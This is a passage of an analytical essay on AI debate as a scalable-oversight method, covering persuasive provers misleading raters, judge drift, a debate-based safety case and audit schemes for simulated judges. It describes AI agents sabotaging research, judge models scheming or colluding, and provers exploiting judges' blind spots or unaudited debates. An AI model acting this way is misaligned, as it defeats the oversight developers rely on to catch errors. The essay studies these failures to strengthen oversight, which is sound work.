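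Real raters have weaknesses too, and susceptibility to persuasion may be the most serious. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If models can persuade members of the public this well, they can probably persuade some raters to give a wrong verdict.

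The theory of debate strengthens this objection. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that provers can predict a rater's answer to any query. A prover with that ability could test 5,000 wordings against its own predictions and pick one that would mislead raters, without consulting anyone. The fact that people are slow and expensive to question therefore protects a developer less as provers get better at predicting raters' answers.

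I would expect raters to keep some advantage, though, for three reasons drawn from the protocol itself.

Raters differ, so wording that misleads one may not mislead the next, whereas a fixed simulator fails the same way every time. Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion in dialogue, while a rater here answers one narrow question that the opposing prover has chosen. Once someone notices a trick, the developer can warn the raters about it the same day.

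### Keeping up with change

A simulator that matched people last year may not match them now. The provers may have started producing arguments unlike any in its training data, or the people may have changed their minds, for example after a court ruling gave a familiar phrase a new meaning. Neither problem can be detected from the simulator's own scores, which may keep rising, as the imitation's scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

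A developer can detect some warning signs without human raters by including mathematics problems with known answers or comparing the verdicts of several models. These methods can show that a judge has become less accurate, but not whether it still agrees with people on questions that have no answer key.

A fairly small number of new ratings can fill this gap. If a developer collected 300 each month, a fall in agreement from 90 to 80 per cent would usually be distinguishable from chance variation, but a fall from 90 to 87 per cent could easily go unnoticed. So the need to detect drift is a reason to sample regularly, but not to have people decide every debate.

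### After training ends

Once training ends, no raters take part, and A's answer stands unless B objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not specify what should happen after an objection. The user could discard the answer, ask a simulator to settle the dispute, or ask a person.

The choice affects how useful the system is. Suppose A performs 10,000 tasks and gets 2 per cent of them wrong, and B objects to 90 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones.

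| | A's answer is right | A's answer is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B objects | 490 | 180 | 670 |
| B stays silent | 9,310 | 20 | 9,330 |
| Total | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |

Only about 0.2 per cent of the unchallenged answers are wrong, a tenfold improvement. But 73 per cent of B's objections are mistaken, so a user who discarded every disputed answer would lose 490 correct ones. Raters could settle the 670 disputes with a small fraction of the work needed to check all 10,000 answers, but they would not catch the 20 wrong answers that B did not object to.

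These figures also assume that B is as careful in use as it was in training, when it had something to win. Irving gave 80,000 Hours an example of behaviour failing to carry over. Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022, had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When its developers also trained it to write poetry, it still answered questions inoffensively but would write very racist poems. A critic that reliably finds mistakes in literature reviews might similarly overlook them in contracts.

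A developer can respond by continuing to train the model while people use it, which requires a judge for as long as the system operates. The most detailed safety argument based on debate relies on this continued training.

### A safety case with a simulated judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Marie Davidsen Buhl and three colleagues at AISI, sketches one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

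Buhl and colleagues divide the argument into four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. This share stays small in deployment, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Human judgement enters at the second claim. Nobody can check the agent's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that is far too large to run. This procedure would expand every possible argument and counterargument and have a human judge, or a simulation of one, decide every branch. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

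The procedure's answers depend on the judges at the ends of the branches. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume good "(simulated) human inputs", which requires both that the human judgements are not systematically wrong about reality and that the simulated judge does not differ systematically from the people it simulates.

| What the developer must show | Suggested evidence | What could undermine it |
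|---|---|---|
| People judge without large systematic errors | Trial debates, with known answers in fields such as mathematics and a search for known biases elsewhere | Results from mathematics may not carry over, some biases may be unknown, and nobody knows how low the error must be |
| The simulated judge does not differ systematically from people | Tests showing that the judge model is incapable of scheming | A sufficiently capable judge model may fail these tests |

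The simulator's error rate is at most the sum of people's error rate and the rate at which the simulator disagrees with them. If people are wrong about 3 per cent of queries and the simulator disagrees with them on 2 per cent, it is wrong about at most 5 per cent. But the bound is useful only when both rates are low. In the COVID-19 study, people were wrong 29.9 per cent of the time and GPT-4o with a persona disagreed with them 33.9 per cent of the time. These rates give a bound of 63.8 per cent, although GPT-4o was wrong only 21.5 per cent of the time. The comparison with people is necessary when the correct answers are unknown, but a developer who knows them would do better to measure the simulator's accuracy directly.

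The evidence for the simulated judge doesn't adequately cover unintentional errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing the judge's capacity for deception because they are mainly concerned that it might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. But in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, the judge never changed, and the model still learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. A convincing safety case would also need new human ratings of the queries that the current provers produce, to compare with the simulated judge's answers.

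Trial debates also have limits as evidence. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models become less accurate after a few turns of back-and-forth argument, while people can debate for hours. If future models can sustain a long argument, raters who coped with today's short debates may not cope with longer ones.

Even a perfect judge of individual queries would miss some errors. For example, a prover might define a term differently in two parts of an argument. If the judges see only the ends of the branches, each answer can be right even though the argument is invalid. Cross-examination can catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate, the example Buhl and colleagues use, does not.

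### How few errors are few enough

Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that the agent chooses each remaining error to do as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotage would take a certain number of bad actions, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many before the next reset.

For example, suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. If errors are independent and occur in 0.1 per cent of actions, the agent makes two on average, and the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. At 1 per cent, it makes 20 on average, and the chance of ten or more is above 99 per cent. The safety of the arrangement can therefore depend on whether the judge's systematic error rate is closer to 0.1 or 1 per cent.

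The agent might also concentrate its errors. An average of two errors per run could mean ten in one run out of five and none in the others, so the average alone cannot rule out sabotage in 20 per cent of runs. A developer would need evidence that errors do not cluster, or that the agent cannot recognise when they would do most harm.

As an extra precaution, a version of the model trained to check papers debates each finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every debate. If each debate independently had a 10 per cent chance of missing a flaw, three debates would all miss it 1 time in 1,000. But if the simulated judge consistently fails to recognise that type of flaw, all three debates miss it together, and the chance stays close to 10 per cent.

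Real raters could in principle judge these debates. If each of the 2,000 actions led to one two-minute human answer, a run would need about 67 hours of work, so six raters could keep up with one agent. A company that ran 1,000 copies would need almost 6,000 raters at a time, and at that scale a simulator becomes hard to avoid.

The research setting makes the judge's task easier. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements, so the correct answer seldom depends on what people think. They also restrict the argument to low-stakes uses, where a few errors can do only limited damage. Even so, they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure. Their suggestions include better tools for judges and rules that let debaters block queries on which people are likely to be biased. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.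 It lacks, for example, a guarantee that the models are not avoiding high-reward strategies during training, and they note that this guarantee is much less useful if the judge rewards the wrong things.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case guides the reduction of hazards throughout a system's life. The criticism applies to any safety case that measures a judge's agreement with people only once. It applies less to Buhl and colleagues' continuous training, but only if someone also keeps checking the judge that supplies the rewards.

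Researchers also disagree about how much any such argument could achieve. *Transcript*, published by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), is the text of an August 2026 debate between Irving and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Yudkowsky opened by saying that he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions, and Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. If Yudkowsky is right, a better judge would not be enough to make the safety case succeed. Irving is not confident in existing methods either, and told 80,000 Hours that none of those in use definitely works at scale.

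### Sharing the work between raters and a simulator

A developer can use a simulator to decide most debates and have human raters check some of its verdicts. The main question is which verdicts the raters should check.

The simplest method is to pick the judgements to audit at random. As with the random checks on a single prover, if 300 audits find no disagreement, the simulator's error rate is below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But a rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 100 errors in a transcript of 10,000 judgements. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, the developer would need about 3,000 audits without a disagreement.

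These figures assume that people agree with one another. If 10 per cent of readers dissent on a typical query, a simulator that always gives the majority answer will disagree with about 30 of 300 individual raters. One extra error in every 100 queries would raise that count to roughly 32 or 33, but chance often moves it by five. The developer would need several thousand ratings, or a panel of raters for each audited query, to notice the difference.

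An average is also a poor guide to how the simulator performs on queries that an adversary chooses. Suppose the simulator always fails on one type of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the test set. An audit of 300 random queries from that set has a 97 per cent chance of missing it, but a prover that discovers the weakness can use it in every debate. The developer should therefore sample from the provers' latest debates instead of from a fixed test set. Once 5 per cent of those debates exploit the weakness, an audit of 60 chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

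In training, random audits can do more than measure errors. They can also correct the provers' incentives. Let s be A's payoff according to the simulator, h its payoff according to raters, and q the probability of an audit. The developer pays A

- s if there is no audit, and
- s + (h − s)/q if there is one.

On average this equals h, whatever the query. Suppose A wins with a false entry that the simulator accepts and raters would reject, so s = 1 and h = 0. If q is 1 per cent, then in 99 debates out of 100 A receives 1, and in the other it receives −99. A therefore gains nothing on average, even though the simulator accepts the false entry every time. This works only if the provers cannot predict which debates the developer will audit, so the developer should decide whether to audit a debate after it has ended.

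The drawback is that corrections are rare and large. If the simulator's verdict differs from the raters' in 1 per cent of debates, auditing 1 per cent of 10,000 debates produces about one correction, while auditing 10 per cent produces about ten, each a tenth as large. Training may progress slowly with so few corrections, and a trick that appears in one debate in 10,000 could go uncorrected for a very long time.

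Raters could instead concentrate on disputes. The losing prover could appeal from the simulator to a person, with a small penalty if the appeal fails. If a successful appeal gains 1 point and a failed one loses 0.25, the prover gains on average by appealing when the chance of success is above 20 per cent. A prover that understands people better than the simulator does will then point out the simulator's mistakes. But nobody will appeal if the provers share the simulator's mistake, or if the losing prover has not noticed it.

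A third option is to ask people whenever the simulator's confidence is low. This makes sense for ordinary hard cases, such as a study that divides opinion almost evenly, but it is weak against a prover trained against the simulator. Since doubtful cases go to people, a false claim gets through only if the simulator accepts it with high confidence, so training will favour those claims.

| Cases that go to raters | Mistakes they can catch | Mistakes that can escape |
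|---|---|---|
| A random sample | Any type of mistake that is common in current debates | Rare mistakes, including a single well-chosen lie |
| Appeals by the losing prover | Rare mistakes that a prover recognises | Mistakes that the provers share |
| Cases where the simulator is unsure | Ordinary hard cases | Confident mistakes |

The methods work best together. Appeals use a small number of ratings efficiently while the provers remain good critics, but both appeals and checks based on the simulator's uncertainty require some model to detect a possible mistake. A developer who can afford only a few hundred ratings should therefore reserve some for random audits, which can reveal a mistake that every model involved has made.
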